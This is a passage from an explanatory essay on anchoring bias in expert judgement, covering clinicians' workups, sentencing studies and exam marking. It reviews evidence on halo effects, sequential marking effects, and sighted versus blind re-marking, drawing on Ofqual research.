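| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row is the most important. Patients with "heart failure" in their notes turned out to have a clot about as often as other patients. Doctors would have been right to test them less if their risk had been lower, so the similar rates suggest that the note led doctors to look for clots too rarely or too late.

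Nobody assigned the notes at random in this observational study, and nurses presumably wrote "heart failure" when it seemed likely. According to JournalFeed's *anchoring does triage information bias our workup*, 43.6 per cent of patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had been in hospital for it before, compared with 25.5 per cent of the rest. Ly and colleagues adjusted for this, but not for everything a doctor would notice, such as swelling in both legs or coughing up blood. Patients who blamed their heart when talking to the nurse may have done so with the doctor too, and the doctor could have been responding to them rather than to the note. JournalFeed adds that doctors sometimes order the tests counted as clot tests for other reasons.

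The data also do not rule out a real difference in risk. Only about 4,400 visits had a note mentioning heart failure, so the unadjusted rate of diagnosis during those visits, 0.05 per cent, amounts to about two patients. At the rate for the other visits, there would have been ten or eleven. The confidence interval for diagnoses within 30 days includes a risk about a fifth lower for patients with such a note than for the others. Doctors tested them about a third less, so lower risk could explain part of the difference in testing but probably not all of it.

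The study is good evidence that something about these visits steered doctors away from clots, and moderate evidence that the note did. It had no novices for comparison, so it can't show whether doctors are more or less prone to anchoring than anyone else.

### What the legal studies show together

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals. As mentioned earlier, the average effect was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one.

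Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. They corrected for it with trim-and-fill, a method that adds estimated results when a lopsided pattern suggests that small studies with weak effects are missing. This added 14 effects to each set and lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. Such corrections work badly when the true effects vary between studies, as they do here, and the few unpublished results the researchers could find weren't consistently smaller than the published ones. Still, the corrected figures are probably a better guide than the originals.

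Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both sets of studies.

| Comparison | Laypeople | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the professionals included 244 law students. These studies suggest that legal training protects people from anchoring only a little, if at all.

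### Do experts anchor more, or less?

Townson's dissertation reached the opposite conclusion. The average correlation between anchor and answer was 0.504 in 14 samples of experts and 0.378 in 50 samples of amateurs. The correlation was also higher for experts in the legal studies alone (0.439 versus 0.362), even though Townson drew on many of the same experiments as Bystranowski and colleagues.

Townson's overall result is heavily influenced by one sample of 191 doctors, whose correlation of 0.73 is the highest of any expert group in the analysis. Without that sample, the expert average falls to about 0.43, and the gap between experts and amateurs shrinks by more than half.

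Publication bias may account for some of the remaining difference. Judges and doctors are hard to recruit, so the expert samples were smaller, averaging 54 people compared with 131 for amateurs. Selective publication inflates the results of small studies most, so it would raise the average anchoring effect more for experts than for amateurs.

Townson's averages also mostly compare experts on one task with amateurs on another. Comparisons that give both groups the same kind of problem are more informative. The estate agents were slightly less anchored than the students. In a 2008 study by Kaustia and colleagues, which Townson lists, the correlation was 0.27 for finance professionals and 0.63 for students. Englich and Soder's sentencing experiments had less clear results, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.40 for experts, and 0.28 and 0.53 for amateurs.

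Even these comparisons can mislead, because people who become judges or fund managers differ from students in more than expertise. Mayer and Rebholz, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, avoided this problem in two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total. They trained some participants to be experts in a perceptual estimation task and left others untrained. The trained participants were less anchored.

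This is the best evidence that expertise itself reduces anchoring, but a short training session in a laboratory is very different from a career as a judge. This evidence and the comparisons on matching tasks make a modest protective effect more likely than the harmful effect Townson found.

### Can the relevance of the anchor settle the conflict?

Expertise may help people both to reject bad anchors and to recognise good ones, which would reconcile these findings. Suppose a prosecutor demands forty years for shoplifting. A judge knows this is absurd, while someone with no legal knowledge may wonder whether the law is harsher than they thought. If the prosecutor demands nine months, the judge knows the figure is realistic and that prosecutors usually have reasons for their demands. Experts might therefore look resistant in studies with absurd anchors and suggestible in studies with plausible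 ones.

The argument has a weakness. Under the weighting formula from the previous section, a relevant number should usually affect an expert less than a novice, because the expert has better information to set against it. Suppose a listing price is typically wrong by £20,000, an agent's own valuation by £20,000 and a student's by £60,000. If these errors are independent, the agent should move halfway towards the listing price and the student nine-tenths of the way. The expert should move further than the novice only if the novice fails to see how informative the number is.

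Townson's legal studies offer a rough test. Some gave participants a meaningful anchor, such as a sum based on the victim's income, and others a meaningless one, such as the cost of renovating a courtroom. Townson found an average correlation of 0.466 for meaningful anchors and 0.313 for meaningless ones. The following averages also divide the studies by expertise.

| | Meaningful anchor | Meaningless anchor |
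|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0.44 (192 people) | 0.29 (191 people) |
| Experts | 0.53 (91 people) | 0.36 (133 people) |

The experts' figure in the right-hand column is the higher of the two, whereas we would expect it to be lower if experts were better at discarding worthless numbers. All of those experts came from the three experiments that included the dice, where the number came from a worthless source but was a realistic criminal sentence. Experts may be good at spotting absurd values and still be influenced by a believable value from an absurd source.

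The 0.53 for experts comes from a single study, in which judges saw a figure in evidence they were legally required to ignore. Townson classed the figure as meaningful because it was informative about the case, while Bystranowski and colleagues counted inadmissible figures as irrelevant.

The evidence on extreme or implausible anchors is no clearer. Townson put the anchors in both the doctors' study and the finance study in this category, but the doctors were the most anchored of all the expert groups and the finance professionals were among the least.

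Mayer and Rebholz ran the most direct test because they varied both relevance and expertise. They expected relevant anchors to have a stronger effect, but their results on relevance were inconclusive in both experiments. In studies with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found only a small difference between the average effects of irrelevant anchors (0.52) and relevant ones (0.59). Relevance may still explain part of the conflict, but the weaknesses in Townson's comparison are a simpler explanation.

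### Knowledge, familiarity with the scale, and confidence

An experienced examiner usually knows the subject, has used the marking scale for years and feels sure of the mark, but these don't always go together. A historian who has just moved from a university that marks out of 20 to one that marks out of 100 knows the subject but is new to the scale. Researchers have tested subject knowledge most often and familiarity with a scale occasionally. They have also measured confidence, but without varying it to test its effect.

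Most results suggest that subject knowledge gives some protection against anchoring. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, review an experiment in which Americans were less anchored on questions about the United States than on questions about India, while Indians showed the reverse. This design is useful because each group served as both expert and novice. But Cheek et al. also describe a study that found no sign that knowing about German cars protected people from anchors when they estimated car prices.

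Cheek and colleagues also tested people's knowledge of their own behaviour. In one experiment, they analysed 109 people who had just solved 22 simple sums correctly. When asked whether they had solved more or fewer than 11, people estimated 16.5 on average, and when asked about 33, they estimated 29.2. Another experiment found that anchors influenced people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as those of other people's. Having done all the sums didn't mean that people had counted them, just as an examiner may know medieval history very well without having a firm sense of whether an essay deserves 58 or 64.

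That sense may depend more on experience with the scale. Mussweiler and Englich studied Germans' price estimates around the switch from the mark to the euro, as Cheek and colleagues recount. Anchors had more effect on estimates in euros before the switch and on estimates in marks several months after it. People presumably knew about as much about the goods as before, so the most likely explanation is familiarity with the currency.

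Familiarity doesn't make people immune to anchoring, though. Judges are used to both months and years, yet Rachlinski and colleagues found that they gave shorter sentences when they had to set them in months rather than years. A scale with fixed limits, such as marks out of 100, doesn't reliably help either. In Bystranowski and colleagues' data, anchoring was stronger on such scales in studies with a control group and weaker in studies without one, and neither difference was significant.

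Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has been anchored. In the research Englich reviews, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain about their sentences. Experience may still have improved the judges' legal judgement in ways these experiments didn't measure.

People who trust their own judgement may be less anchored by a colleague's number but more anchored by their own first score. Suppose the grant reviewer from the previous section is exactly as accurate as the specialist but believes that their own typical error is half as large. The reviewer will give the specialist's 8 a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and raise their own score from 5 to 5.6 when it should rise to 6.5. The studies of estate agents, lawyers and doctors can't show how common this is, because all of them used anchors that came from outside the expert's own judgement.

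## Do earlier answers and earlier grades affect the next mark?

Earlier answers and grades can affect the next mark, usually by pulling it towards them. In the better experiments the effect is a few marks out of 100, and some experiments show none. When a marker moves from a student's first answer to the second, the earlier grade is one they gave themselves rather than one given by someone else.

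Daniel Kahneman noticed that a student's first exam essay influenced the mark he gave the second. *Evaluating students* (Bertram, 2012) quotes a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in which he recalls reading each exam booklet from beginning to end. His marks for the two equally weighted essays were suspiciously similar. If the first essay was good, he gave the student the benefit of the doubt about anything vague in the second. He then tried marking everyone's answers to one question before starting on the next. His marks for the same student now often differed, which made him less confident in them, but he still thought the new method was better.

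Even a small pull changes how much each essay counts. Suppose a marker moves the second mark a fraction p of the way towards the first, and the final grade is the average of the two. Then:

weight of the first essay = (1 + p) ÷ 2

If p is 0.2, the first essay counts for 60 per cent of the grade and the second for 40 per cent, even if the weights printed on the exam paper are different.

The pull also makes errors harder to notice, because marks that agree look more trustworthy even though their average is less accurate. If a marker is typically wrong by 6 marks on each of two essays, and the two errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by 6 ÷ √2, or about 4.2 marks, because the errors partly cancel. If the second error is the same as the first, the average is typically wrong by the full 6.

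Kahneman's story illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that it exists. Students who write one good essay tend to write another, so the similar marks he gave to each student's essays may have been right. The later disagreements between a student's marks could also have come from comparing each answer with the previous student's.

### Carry-over within one student's work

An experiment can avoid this by giving every marker the same second piece of work. Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013), in *The Risk of a Halo Bias as a Reason to Keep Students*, randomly assigned psychology lecturers and teaching assistants to grade either a good or a poor oral presentation by the same student. Everyone then graded an unrelated piece of the student's writing. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing about 4.2 more marks out of 100 than those who had seen the poor one.

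A follow-up in 2014 recruited 159 graders from more than 60 disciplines and added a group who saw no presentation. In the poor video, the student wore casual clothes, repeated herself and gave unsophisticated advice about a patient who swallowed sharp objects. In the good one, she wore smarter clothes and make-up, made eye contact and gave detailed advice. The written task was a short email about a different patient, and graders were told to ignore its content and mark only the writing quality.

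Graders who saw the good presentation gave an average of 3.4 more marks than those who saw the poor one, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The group who saw no presentation came in between, but did not differ significantly from either of the others. The overall trend was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It would have fallen just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test. These graders had already marked an average of 1,328 written assignments, so experience didn't remove the risk.

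We can't tell from either experiment what carried over. The student's clothes, manner and competence all changed together, so graders may have responded to her appearance. Graders who saw a video also marked it out of 100 just before marking the email, so that first mark may have acted as an anchor.

Another experiment used written reports to remove the influence of the pupil's appearance and voice. In it, 79 student teachers and 28 teachers read about a pupil's strong, average or weak performance in one unnamed subject. They then all read the same report of average performance in another subject. Participants graded the second subject higher after a strong first report and lower after a weak one. The first report also described the pupil's concentration and behaviour, so the effect may still have come from a general impression of the pupil (a halo effect) rather than from the first grade.

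Real coursework shows a similar pattern. *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?* (Gurung, Botelho and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2007 study by Dennis of undergraduate projects that two people graded independently. Having two graders helps separate a halo from real ability. If students who analyse well also write well, one grader's mark for analysis should predict the other grader's mark for writing. If it predicts the first grader's own mark for writing even better, the difference suggests a halo.

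Dennis found a substantial halo effect, although the graders were experts who marked each project as they read it. The effect was stronger between different marks for the same section than between marks for different sections, so a single overall impression of the student can't fully explain it. Supervisors who had worked with the student showed no more halo than graders who hadn't. Because the study was not an experiment, it can't show that an earlier mark changed a later one.

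*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) gives the broadest estimate of how irrelevant information affects grading. It pooled 20 experiments with 1,935 graders and found an average effect of 0.36, less than half the 0.825 in the main anchoring meta-analysis. The experiments also covered students' ethnicity, attractiveness and educational difficulties, so 0.36 isn't an estimate for earlier performance alone. No type of information had a significantly larger effect than the others.

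### Seeing an earlier grade

Teachers often know a student's record before they mark new work. In 1990, Jean-Paul Caverni and Jean-Luc Péris reported that earlier grades acted as anchors when teachers marked. Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt (2009) found the same when they varied what teachers knew about a student's previous performance. Tobisch and Dresel (2016), in *Herkunftsbezogene Disparitäten bei Lehrkrafturteilen*, a German review and experiment on how pupils' backgrounds affect teachers' judgements, describe the 2009 study as quasi-experimental, which usually means that not every comparison was randomized.

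A newer randomised trial found no such effect. *Exploring the Influence of Anonymity and Prior-Performance on Teacher Grading Behavior* (2023) studied teachers who set and mark mathematics work on a computer platform. It varied whether they saw information about a student's earlier performance and whether they saw a name, which was a pseudonym. Neither made a significant difference to the grades teachers gave.

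This result counts against a large effect in that setting, but it doesn't show that essay markers can safely look at earlier grades. Explanations of mathematical reasoning probably leave less room for interpretation than essays do. A teacher may also care less about a made-up student's record than about the record of a student they have taught all year. When teachers in the trial marked answers that they had already graded in class, with the real names visible, their new grades differed from the old ones.

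Gurung and colleagues had seen something similar in a pilot study. Nine teachers marked answers from their own students on a scale from 0 to 4, then marked them again without names the following month. On average they gave 0.16 points more when they knew who had written the answer (95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.46). Six of the nine were more generous to named students and three were harsher. No teacher marked the answers twice with the names visible, so we don't know how much the grades would have changed on a second marking anyway.

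The teachers' explanations suggest that knowing a student can have the opposite effect to anchoring. Several said they considered effort and motivation, and might give a struggling student a higher grade as encouragement, in which case a weak record would raise the next mark. If some teachers compensate while others anchor on the record, the average effect could be close to zero even though the record affects many individual grades.

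Gurung and colleagues analysed 19,446 graded answers. Students with better long-term records got higher grades, but this link disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between teachers. Doing well on earlier parts of the same problem still predicted a higher grade. That may be a halo effect, or those students may have understood the topic better.

### When is a past grade fair evidence?

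Readers of Bertram's post disagreed about whether Kahneman had been biased. One argued that a good first answer makes a good second answer more likely, just as a basketball star who has scored once is more likely than an amateur to score again. Another replied that someone betting on the next shot may use this fact, but the referee judging it may not.

The referee comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that using past grades can make marks more accurate on average. Suppose a marker's reading of an essay is typically wrong by 8 marks, and students' essays typically differ from their own past average by 8 marks. If these differences are independent, the formula for combining evidence gives the marker's reading and the past average equal weight. The resulting marks will typically be wrong by about 5.7 instead of 8.

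This gain leaves students whose work has changed worse off. The table below shows the average mark each of three students would get.

| Student | Past average | True score of this essay | Mark based on the essay alone | Mark averaged with the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 55 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Steady | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Slipping | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 |

The improving student wrote a better essay than the slipping student but gets a lower mark. If examiners have promised to grade each piece on its merits, a smaller average error doesn't justify that result. Letting earlier grades influence the new mark also counts old work twice if the final result already includes those grades.

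Past grades are legitimate evidence when the task is to judge the student rather than the essay. A teacher who has to predict next year's results, choose a suitable class or decide who needs extra help should use the whole record. Averaging several marks for a final result is also fine, as long as each piece counts only once.

Earlier answers in the same exam are sometimes relevant too. If a student makes an arithmetic slip in part (a) and uses the wrong figure correctly in part (b), the marker needs to see part (a) to mark part (b) fairly. Another reader of Bertram's post pointed out that students may explain an idea fully in the first essay and only briefly in the second, because they expect the same person to read both. The marker should use the earlier answer to understand what the student means, but shouldn't give a vague sentence more credit because the previous essay was brilliant.

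### Why the previous candidate can push marks either way

Another student's work may also influence a marker. Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, recalls taking oral finals on the same days as two friends and debating whether the strongest of them should go first. A brilliant first exam might make all three look good or make the other two look worse. They tried both orders and got different results.

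Early experiments mostly found contrast, in which a good piece of work lowers the mark given to the next. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), a study of exam marking in China, reviews several of these experiments. In one from 1975, Hales and Tokar found that college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones.

Experienced professionals can also show contrast. In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2012, Peter Yeates and colleagues asked 41 senior doctors to score videos of trainees interviewing patients. About half of the doctors began with three good performances and the rest with three poor ones. All of them then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. Doctors who had started with good performances gave an average score of 2.7, while those who had started with poor ones gave 3.4.

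In live essay marking, however, researchers have found assimilation, in which a good essay raises the mark given to the next one. Attali (2011) found that professional raters on a large standardised test gave scores close to the ones they had just given. The effect was smaller when more time passed between essays.

The Chinese data come from a university entrance exam in which 88 markers scored 67,500 English essays over five days. A computer distributed the essays at random, so the quality of one essay should not have predicted the quality of the next. Marks of 16 or more out of 20 counted as high. After adjustment for students' results on the rest of the test, an essay scored about 1.8 marks more if all nine essays before it had received high marks than if none had.

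Nine high marks in a row were very rare. A more typical comparison, between having four high marks among the previous nine and having only one, gives a difference of 0.59 marks, equivalent to about 3 out of 100. This is close to the effect of the oral presentation in the 2014 experiment.

The size of the effect varied a great deal between markers. For the most affected, the difference between nine earlier high marks and none was 4.5 marks, while seven of the 88 showed no clear effect. Experienced markers were less affected, which fits the modest protection from expertise described in the previous section. The effect was larger for markers whose scores more often differed enough from a colleague's to need a third marking.

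Earlier essays may not have caused all of this. A marker who becomes more lenient for an hour will give a run of high marks even if no essay influences the next. Gurung and colleagues examined 219,189 mathematics answers and found no sign that average grades drifted during marking sessions, but individual teachers could still have drifted in opposite directions.

The usual explanation for the conflicting results is that the direction of the effect depends on whether the marker sees the two pieces of work as similar. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* suggests that assimilation is more likely when the work looks alike, when markers feel confident, and when they lack the time or energy to compare pieces carefully. All three conditions are common in live marking, where tired professionals read hundreds of short essays on one topic. The early experiments instead used inexperienced markers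 and put a mediocre essay next to much better or worse ones, which makes contrast more likely.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in marking is weak. The doctors in the *JAMA* experiment were experienced and still showed contrast. A 2008 analysis by Ramineni used a method similar to the Chinese study's and also found contrast in the United States medical licensing exam.

Haar tested the role of similarity in three experiments with 170 people, most of them students. Participants graded two pupils who had each answered eight questions. The first pupil got either one or seven right, and the second always got four right. To influence how participants compared the pupils, Haar had them look for either similarities or differences between two pictures. They did this before the grading in the first two experiments, and between grading the first pupil and the second in the third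 experiment.

Across the three experiments, the second pupil's average grade was 2.18 after a strong first pupil and 2.54 after a weak one, on a German scale where 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. That is assimilation of about a third of a grade. According to Haar's summary, the direction of the effect depended on whether participants focused on similarities or differences, but this interaction wasn't significant in any of the experiments or in the combined data. In the first experiment, which came closest to the predicted pattern, looking for differences reduced the assimilation but didn't produce contrast.

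So similarity is the leading explanation for why a strong predecessor sometimes helps the next candidate and sometimes harms them, but nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen in a particular case.

### What happens when different examiners mark each question

Exam boards can prevent carry-over within a script by using item-level marking. They scan each script, split it into questions and send the questions to different examiners, who don't see the student's other answers. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, reported in its review *Quality of Marking* (2014) that boards marked 45 per cent of scripts this way in summer 2012.

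The most direct test in the review is a study by Black and Curcin, in which 12 examiners marked 50 scripts twice. Half marked whole scripts first and then individual questions, and the other half did the reverse. When they marked whole scripts, their impression from earlier answers seemed to affect later marks. This halo effect and the most extreme errors in students' grades disappeared when they marked question by question.

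Yet item-level marking did not make students more likely to get the correct grade. The halo may have been too small to move many students across a grade boundary, or other errors may have mattered more. Examiners also tended to be harsh or lenient on particular questions rather than on whole scripts, which left less severity to average out by sharing a script among several examiners. With only 50 scripts, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

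Cronbach's alpha measures how closely students' marks on different questions agree, so a halo would raise it even if it made the marks less accurate. Alpha was 0.795 when examiners marked whole scripts and 0.752 when they marked separate questions. Ofqual suggests that examiners may therefore have been slightly more consistent when they marked whole scripts, but a halo could also explain the difference. Kahneman's marks also looked more consistent before he changed his method.

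The other evidence in the review is harder to interpret. When two A level geography papers switched to item-level marking and later back, reliability appeared to improve under item-level marking, especially for the strongest students. In a 2003 trial of GCSE English, the correlation between two examiners' marks rose from 0.70 to 0.91 on the higher paper but fell from 0.82 to 0.71 on the foundation paper. That trial also moved the marking from paper to screen, so it can't isolate the effect of splitting up the scripts.

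Item-level marking also leaves examiners open to influence from other candidates' answers, and could even increase that influence. An examiner who marks 200 answers to the same question sees very similar work in quick succession, which is when assimilation seems most likely.

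## What happens when a second examiner can see the first mark?

A second examiner who can see the first mark usually gives one much closer to it than an examiner marking a clean copy would. This anchoring effect isn't necessarily harmful. In the best available experiment, examiners who could see the first marks came slightly closer to the true score than a single examiner marking afresh.

A second examiner can re-mark a script that still carries the first examiner's marks and comments (a sighted re-mark) or a clean copy (a blind re-mark). Roger Murphy published the classic comparison of the two in 1979. The abstract, on the website of the exam board AQA, explains that two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of the same 200 scripts, after Murphy had removed the original marks and comments from half of them. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) gives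 Murphy's results.

| | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the original mark | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Average difference from the original mark | 2.74 | 5.51 |

The correlations look similar, but the average difference halved. If examiners form their own view of each script and then move a fixed fraction of the way towards the first mark, the average difference shrinks by the same fraction. On this assumption, Murphy's examiners moved about halfway (1 − 2.74 ÷ 5.51 ≈ 0.5), which would be the right amount for the two equally accurate examiners described earlier.

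In 2007, Carmen Vidal Rodeiro had examiners re-mark 200 scripts in each of two GCSE subjects (GCSEs are the exams that most pupils in England take at 16). In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 scripts sighted, with the first marks visible, and the other 100 blind. Between them, they marked all 200 scripts both ways. Each of them saw different scripts in the sighted and blind halves, which leaves a little doubt about the comparison. Two less senior assistant examiners also marked 100 scripts each, all blind.

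| | Senior, sighted | Senior, blind | Assistant, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek: same mark as the original | 50% | 17% | 16% |
| Classical Greek: average difference, out of 60 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 2.16 |
| English: same mark as the original | 36% | 3% | 8% |
| English: average difference, out of 40 | 1.84 | 5.64 | 4.49 |

Examiners disagreed much more in English, where they had to judge quality instead of looking for specified answers. But in both subjects, seeing the first mark reduced the usual gap between that mark and the senior examiner's by about two-thirds.

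In English, seeing the original marks moved the two senior examiners' standard closer to that of the original examiners. On average, they gave 3.2 more marks than the original examiners when marking blind, but only 0.65 more when they could see the original marks. This corrected the senior examiners if they were too generous, but if the original examiners were too harsh, it hid a problem that affected every pupil.

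### Does the first mark pull, or do the comments inform?

The second examiner may adjust too little from the first mark. McVey, who studied the marking of electronic engineering exams in 1975, thought that second markers start from the first mark and change it only slightly.

But the first examiner's comments may also help the second examiner. A tick in the margin can help them notice a good argument hidden in bad handwriting. Massey and Foulkes argued in 1994 that when two examiners give very different marks, one has probably seen something the other missed. On this view, marking independently is valuable only insofar as it helps examiners reach a fair mark.

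Comments can also mislead. If the first examiner overlooked a good point, it has no tick beside it, so the second examiner may be more likely to overlook it too.

Two studies tried to separate the effect of the marks from that of the comments. In 1996, Newton removed the marks from GCSE mathematics scripts but left the comments, ticks and crosses. Examiners who saw these annotations did not agree with the original marks significantly more than examiners who didn't. This suggests that the mark has more influence than the comments, although examiners already agree so closely in mathematics that comments have little room to increase agreement. In 1984, Wilmut had compared clean scripts, scripts with comments only and scripts with both, and found no differences, which is hard to reconcile with Murphy's results.

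A better experiment would secretly raise the visible mark by five on a random half of the scripts and leave the comments unchanged. If the second marks were also higher on those scripts, the visible mark itself would be the cause.

Vidal Rodeiro's English data allow a rough check on whether sighted examiners added any judgement of their own. The assistants marked blind, so their marks provide an independent comparison. Their marks correlated at 0.74 with the sighted marks, 0.70 with the original marks and 0.68 with the senior examiners' blind marks. If the sighted examiners had only copied the first mark, the first two correlations would have been equal. The slightly higher correlation with the sighted marks is what we would expect if those marks combined two people's judgements. However, the differences are small, and in Classical Greek all three correlations were about 0.95.

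### What does a second mark add?

Some exam systems use double marking, in which two examiners mark every script and the final mark combines both. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) tested whether double marking works as well when the second examiner can see the first mark. The scripts came from a GCSE English paper marked out of 54 and a business studies paper for slightly older students marked out of 55. Fearnley used the same 100 scripts in the sighted and blind conditions, which removed the doubt about Murphy's comparison.

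In each subject, 16 assistant examiners marked blind, and Fearnley later paired them at random. Another 16 in English and 14 in business studies worked in sighted pairs, where the second examiner could see the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley then checked whether a pair's average mark was closer than a single examiner's mark to the one given by a senior examiner working independently.

| Average distance from the senior examiner's mark | One examiner | Pair |
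|---|---|---|
| English, blind | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| English, sighted | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Business studies, blind | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Business studies, sighted | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Pairing examiners brought marks 0.7 or 0.8 closer to the senior examiner's when the second examiner could not see the first mark. When the second examiner could see it, pairing brought marks 0.4 closer in English and no closer in business studies. As with Kahneman's essay marks, averaging achieves little if the second mark largely repeats the first.

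Before any averaging, the sighted examiners were no more accurate than the blind ones. In English the two groups were about equally close to the senior examiner, and in business studies the sighted group was further away. Averaging adds nothing when an examiner has already made good use of the first mark, so its failure to help doesn't by itself prove that the sighted marks were bad. But if the sighted examiners had made good use of the first mark, they should have been more accurate than the blind ones.

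The sighted and blind groups contained different examiners, though, and the business studies examiners in the sighted group were unusually generous. They gave 28.2 marks on average, compared with 25.6 in the blind group and 22.8 from the senior examiner. Seeing a colleague's mark can't correct an examiner's generosity if the colleague is also too generous.

Senior examiners may be influenced by earlier marks too. In English, one senior examiner marked scripts that already carried the marks of two assistants, who happened to be the harshest of all 32. This examiner gave an average of 33.6, compared with 35.1 from the senior examiner who saw no marks. Seeing the assistants' marks may have lowered the average, but the examiner who saw them could simply have been stricter.

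Even blind double marking may not be worth the effort. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes strong results from older studies. In a 1964 experiment, for example, four biology teachers marked answers from 290 pupils. The average correlation was 0.64 between two teachers' marks and 0.84 between the averaged marks of two pairs. Some of the pairs compared presumably shared a teacher, which would inflate the second figure. The reliability formula given earlier for adding questions to a test also works for adding markers, and it predicts a correlation of 0.78 between pairs.

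More recent studies found smaller gains from double marking. In the largest study, Beth Black used 512,224 marks from real exams and found that it would give very few more students the right grade. No exam board offering GCSEs and A levels in England used double marking at the time of the review. Double marking all of the roughly 16 million scripts from the summer of 2012 would have required twice as many examiners.

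### Which kind of re-mark comes closest to the true score?

All these studies compare one examiner's mark with another's. A student who challenges a result would find it more useful to know which kind of re-mark is most accurate. Ofqual tested this in 2015 with 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exam papers. All the scripts had been reviewed the year before because a school had questioned the mark.

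The examiners used four procedures:

- In a sighted review, they could see the first marks and comments, and were supposed to change a mark only if they couldn't justify it.
- In a review with tolerance, they did the same, but Ofqual then restored the first mark unless the new one differed from it by more than two marks (or, in another version, three).
- In a single blind re-mark, one examiner marked a clean copy.
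- In a double blind re-mark, two examiners marked clean copies separately, then discussed any differences by phone and agreed a mark.

Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging all its single blind re-marks. The original marks were within two marks of this estimate in 74 per cent of cases. The double blind re-mark did best, at 86 per cent, and sighted review was second, about five or six percentage points lower. The single blind re-mark did worse than sighted review and about as well as the reviews with tolerance, but better than the original marks.

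Reviewers who could see the first mark still changed between 69 and 79 per cent of the marks, depending on the paper. Blind examiners, who could not see it, gave a different mark from the original on 77 to 88 per cent of scripts, and the differences tended to be larger.

Ofqual's explanation is that a blind examiner avoids the first examiner's influence but introduces new errors, such as misreading a word or missing a point. The examiners seem to have agreed. When Ofqual asked 31 of them which procedure would be best in future, 14 chose sighted review and nobody chose the single blind re-mark.

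Each blind re-mark was included in the average used to estimate the true score, which should have made the blind re-marks look more accurate. Judging from the numbers of scripts and examiners, each average probably contained between 8 and 12 marks. If so, a blind mark would typically look 8 to 12 per cent closer to the true score than an equally accurate mark from outside the average. Even with this advantage, single blind re-marks did worse than sighted review.

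The double blind re-mark benefited even more, because its two examiners started from marks that were already in the average. If they had taken the midpoint of their two marks, the result would have looked 15 to 23 per cent closer to the average than an equally accurate mark that was not included in it. The re-mark's lead over sighted review was small, so it may not have been more accurate.

Another flaw may have favoured sighted review. The examiners did all their sighted reviews before the blind re-marks, so they had already seen the original marks on some or all of the scripts. If they remembered those marks, their blind marks would have moved towards the originals. The estimated true score would then have been too close to the original marks, which would have made sighted review look more accurate. Ofqual thought examiners were unlikely to remember individual marks, since each marked 160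 scripts during the study. That seems reasonable, but using separate examiners to estimate the true score would have avoided the problem.

The ranking also varied between papers. The single blind re-mark did worst on the paper with a few long answers, where examiners have the most room to disagree. On the other two papers, it beat the reviews with tolerance. Overall, the experiment is moderate evidence that a sighted review is more accurate than a single blind re-mark, and weak evidence about whether a double blind re-mark is better still.

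### How can staying close to the first mark reduce error?

Suppose two examiners' marks each vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 3. If the second examiner marks blind and the new mark replaces the old one, the standard deviation is still 3, because the second examiner's error has replaced the first's.

Now suppose the second examiner sees the first mark and moves part of the way towards it. If the two examiners' errors are independent, then:

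standard deviation of the final mark = √(w² × 3² + (1 − w)² × 3²)

Here w is the fraction of the distance that the second examiner moves. Moving halfway gives 3 ÷ √2, or about 2.1. The last column below shows how much of a gross error of 10 marks by the first examiner would remain, leaving out the second examiner's own error.

| Movement towards the first mark | Standard deviation of the final mark | What remains of a 10-mark error |
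|---|---|---|
| None (blind re-mark) | 3.0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 2.1 | 5 |
| Two-thirds of the way | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| All the way | 3.0 | 10 |

For ordinary errors, moving any distance toward the first mark, short of copying it, makes the second mark more accurate. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners moved about two-thirds of the way, which is further than ideal but almost as accurate as moving halfway. So examiners who see the first mark can be strongly anchored to it and still mark more accurately than examiners who aren't anchored.

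Gross errors are different, because moving halfway leaves half of the error in place. Overall, moving halfway still gives a lower average squared error than a blind re-mark as long as fewer than about one in five first marks is wrong by 10. But that average doesn't help a student whose first mark was badly wrong, and students who ask for a review are probably more likely than others to have had a badly marked script.

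Reviewers don't have to correct the same fraction of every error. In Ofqual's experiment, one exam paper included a script that had gained 44 marks in its real review, presumably because of a blunder such as unmarked pages. The largest increase for that paper was 44 marks under sighted review and 45 under the single blind re-mark, so seeing the original mark doesn't seem to have stopped reviewers from correcting the error in full. This matches the earlier distinction between evidence that adds to a first score and evidence that replaces it. Anchoring is probably a greater danger when an essay mark is 10 too low without any obvious blunder, because the reviewer may treat the gap as an ordinary difference of opinion.

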